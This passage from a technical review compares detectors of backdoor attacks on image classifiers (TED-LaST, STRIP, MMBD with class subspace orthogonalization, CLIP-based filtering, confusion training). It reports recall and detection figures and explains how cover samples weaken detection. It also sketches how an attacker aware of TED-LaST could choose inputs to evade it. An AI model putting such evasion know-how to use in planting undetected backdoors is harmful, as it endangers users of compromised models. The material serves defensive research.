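If a clean image has ranks of 3, 2, 1 and 1 in four layers, its rank changes by a total of 2. A triggered image with ranks of 60, 45, 12 and 1 has a total change of 59, even though both images end up equally close to the target class. Cover samples can make the trigger's effect weaker and more dependent on other features, but the trigger still has to move the image's representation from one class to another.

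TED, an earlier version of TED-LaST, used a single standard of normal behaviour for all classes, so a triggered image could escape detection if the network processed it like a normal image of any class. TED-LaST trains a separate outlier detector for each predicted class. It also gives more weight to layers in which that class is well separated from the others.

Mo and colleagues report precision and the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Recall, the share of triggered inputs caught, follows from these two figures:

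recall = F1 × precision / (2 × precision − F1).

The table shows recall on CIFAR-10, calculated from precision and F1 score. For Adaptive-Patch, for example, TED-LaST had a precision of 94.8% and an F1 score of 92.9%, which gives a recall of 91%. The first four attacks use the same square patch. In the two source-specific ones, the source class also determines which of two target classes the model predicts.

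| Attack | STRIP | TED | TED-LaST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, no cover samples | 99% | 91% | 99% |
| Patch, with cover samples | 4% | 83% | 88% |
| Source-specific, no cover samples | 5% | 92% | 97% |
| Source-specific, with cover samples | 95% | 77% | 96% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 4% | 57% | 93% |
| Adaptive-Patch | 1% | 70% | 91% |

Adding an equal number of cover samples to the ordinary patch attack made STRIP almost useless and lowered TED-LaST's recall by 11 percentage points. TeCo checks whether different kinds of image corruption affect an input's prediction consistently. Its recall, calculated the same way, instead rose from 18% to 33%.

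On the source-specific attacks, STRIP caught 5% of the triggered inputs without cover samples and 95% with them, the opposite of what Tang and colleagues' explanation predicts. On GTSRB, it caught about 6% without cover samples and 1% with them. The low figure without cover samples makes some sense, since the overlays may mix up the features that decide between the two targets, but it is hard to see why cover samples would help STRIP so much on only one dataset.

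TED-LaST needs the outputs of all convolutional and linear layers, and 200 clean, correctly labelled images per class. This is 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 but 8,600 for GTSRB, more than a fifth of the size of the GTSRB training set. A company with that many trustworthy images might not need to collect data from untrusted sources.

Mo and colleagues also built stronger attacks by combining cover samples, partial triggers and several target classes. On CIFAR-10, TED-LaST's F1 score was 87.9% against the most complicated of these attacks and 85.6% against the same attack without cover samples. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, its F1 scores ranged from 87.1% to 98.1%.

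These attacks combine existing techniques, and none of them targets the ranks that TED-LaST measures. An attacker who knew the method could train a substitute model and use it to look for source images that are already close to the target class in the early layers, since their representations would not have to move as far.

### Removing a class's own features from the search

Yang, Miller and Kesidis consider a buyer who receives a finished model and has no training data. For each class, MMBD, an existing detector for this situation, searches for an input that raises that class's score as far as possible above all the others. It flags a class if its lead is unusually large. The trigger should increase the target class's lead, but a class with very distinctive features can also have a large lead.

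Their solution, class subspace orthogonalization, makes the search avoid the features that a class normally has. They explain the idea with a simplified linear classifier, in which a class's score is w · y, where y is an image's feature vector and w is the class's weight vector. For a clean class, they assume that w is a weighted sum of the feature vectors of its training images. For the target class it also contains a trigger component:

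w = (sum of clean images) + α·b,

where b is a triggered image and α is its weight. The highest possible score for a vector y of length 1 is the length of w. Suppose the target's clean images contribute (6, 0) and the trigger contributes (0, 2). Then w is (6, 2), with a length of 6.3, and a clean class with a weight vector of length 7 looks more suspicious than the target. If the search may only use vectors at right angles to the class's own clean images, the maximum drops to 0 for the clean class and 2 for the target.

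In real linear classifiers, images from other classes usually subtract from w. A cover sample would therefore subtract some of the trigger from the target's weights. If that reduced the trigger's contribution from 2 to 0.5, the target would be harder to detect, but it would still score above 0. In an ordinary search, its score would be 6.0, still below the clean class's 7.

A deep network is not linear, so in practice the search only penalizes similarity to the class's normal features. The method identifies those features from 10 clean images per class, and it also needs access to the network's internal features.

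The next table shows how often four detectors both found a backdoor with one source class on CIFAR-10 and identified its target class. In each cell, the first figure is for ordinary relabelling and the second is for the mixed-label attack, which adds an equal number of cover samples. "CSO" stands for class subspace orthogonalization.

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | Neural Cleanse with CSO | MMBD | MMBD with CSO |
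|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 94% / 48% | 90% / 66% | 66% / 40% | 96% / 70% |
| Faint chessboard | 70% / 42% | 82% / 54% | 32% / 0% | 78% / 66% |
| Single pixel | 78% / 10% | 96% / 38% | 68% / 20% | 100% / 94% |
| Blended patch | 60% / 48% | 76% / 74% | 52% / 12% | 84% / 78% |
| False alarms on clean models | 28% | 30% | 14% | 4% |

Cover samples lowered the detection rate in all 16 comparisons. The drop was much smaller for MMBD with CSO than for plain MMBD on three of the four triggers. On the fourth, the small patch, both methods' detection rates fell by 26 points. With seven source classes instead of one, cover samples lowered the detection rate of MMBD with CSO by 8 to 36 points on GTSRB and by 20 to 38 points on Tiny ImageNet.

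MMBD detected 98% of Adaptive-Blend models, so an attack designed to defeat searches for clusters was easier to detect than a plain patch with cover samples. This may be because MMBD can test any input, including patterns as strong as the trigger the attacker will use, and does not depend on the weakened triggers in the training data.

These experiments also show that detection depends heavily on the size of the payload, which Yang, Miller and Kesidis kept as small as possible. UNICORN, another detector, had a reported detection rate of 95% when 5% of the training data was poisoned, but 54% in their test with 0.1% poisoned. A defence can therefore look much weaker in a later paper even if the attack uses no cover samples.

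MMBD with CSO was also tested against an attacker who adapted to it. The method should be weakest against a trigger made of the target class's normal features, because its search avoids those features. The attacker therefore chose "dog" as the target class and blended random pieces of a dog's face into the poisoned images. MMBD with CSO still detected every attacked model when the pieces had an opacity of up to 50%, and 90% of the models at 80%. At 80%, people could see the dog's features in some of the images.

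CASSOCK's target-feature trigger follows the same idea, but it comes with cover samples and a changed training loss. It would be a harder test.

### Checking the labels and disrupting the training

A victim who has the poisoned dataset can also look for images whose labels do not match their content. CLIP-guided separation (2025) uses CLIP, a general-purpose model trained on images and captions, to identify training images that are likely to be clean. CLIP was not trained on the poisoned dataset, so the attacker's cover samples did not affect its training. It should therefore detect the mismatch between a stop sign with a sticker and the label "speed limit", even if the victim's own model does not separate payload images from clean ones.

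Cover samples have correct labels, so they should pass this check. That would help the defender, because the trigger would appear only with correct labels in the remaining data used to train a new model. The approach should work less well against clean-label attacks and on specialised classes that CLIP recognises poorly. For example, it could hardly detect that a photograph labelled "chief executive" shows the system administrator.

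Confusion training, which Qi and colleagues proposed in 2022, detects poisoned images by interfering with training. The defender gives random labels to a small set of clean images and trains a model on these and the suspicious data. The random labels stop the model from learning the ordinary features of each class, but they do not contradict the link between the trigger and the target. The defender therefore suspects the images whose labels the model can still predict.

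In principle, cover samples could weaken this signal. TaCT's payload depends on source-class features, which the random labels disrupt. But none of the randomly labelled images carry the trigger, so a rule that combines the trigger with the source class might survive. Regularisation samples pose a different problem because they make the link between trigger and target inconsistent before the defender adds anything. The method needs control over training and a clean set that the attacker has not touched.

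### Comparing results from different papers

The November 2025 review by Abad and colleagues found that defences' effectiveness varied substantially with the experimental setup, which makes published scores an unreliable basis for ranking these methods. In an extreme example, Qi and colleagues found that STRIP caught 99.9% of Adaptive-Patch's triggered test images on CIFAR-10, while Mo and colleagues' figures imply that it caught about 1% with the same type of network.

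Qi and colleagues allowed 10% of clean inputs to be flagged, while Mo and colleagues' figures imply about 5%. This difference in cut-off may explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. The test-time trigger could matter more, since STRIP caught only 5.3% of images with a single patch. But that trigger also rarely worked, and a low detection rate is only a concern if the attack succeeded on the images STRIP missed.

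Comparisons within a single experiment are more reliable, especially when the only change is the addition of cover samples. Yang, Miller and Kesidis report 16 pairs of results of this kind, and Mo and colleagues' tests of patch attacks also allow such comparisons. Most of these results come from CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, so they provide little evidence about larger images.

The comparisons also differ in how free the attacker was to adapt to the defence. TaCT came after Neural Cleanse, STRIP and SentiNet and violated an assumption they shared. TED-LaST and class subspace orthogonalization came after the adaptive attacks. So far, only class subspace orthogonalization has been tested against an attack designed specifically to defeat it, and its own developers designed that attack. Its 98% detection rate was against Adaptive-Blend, which was designed to evade a different kind of detector.
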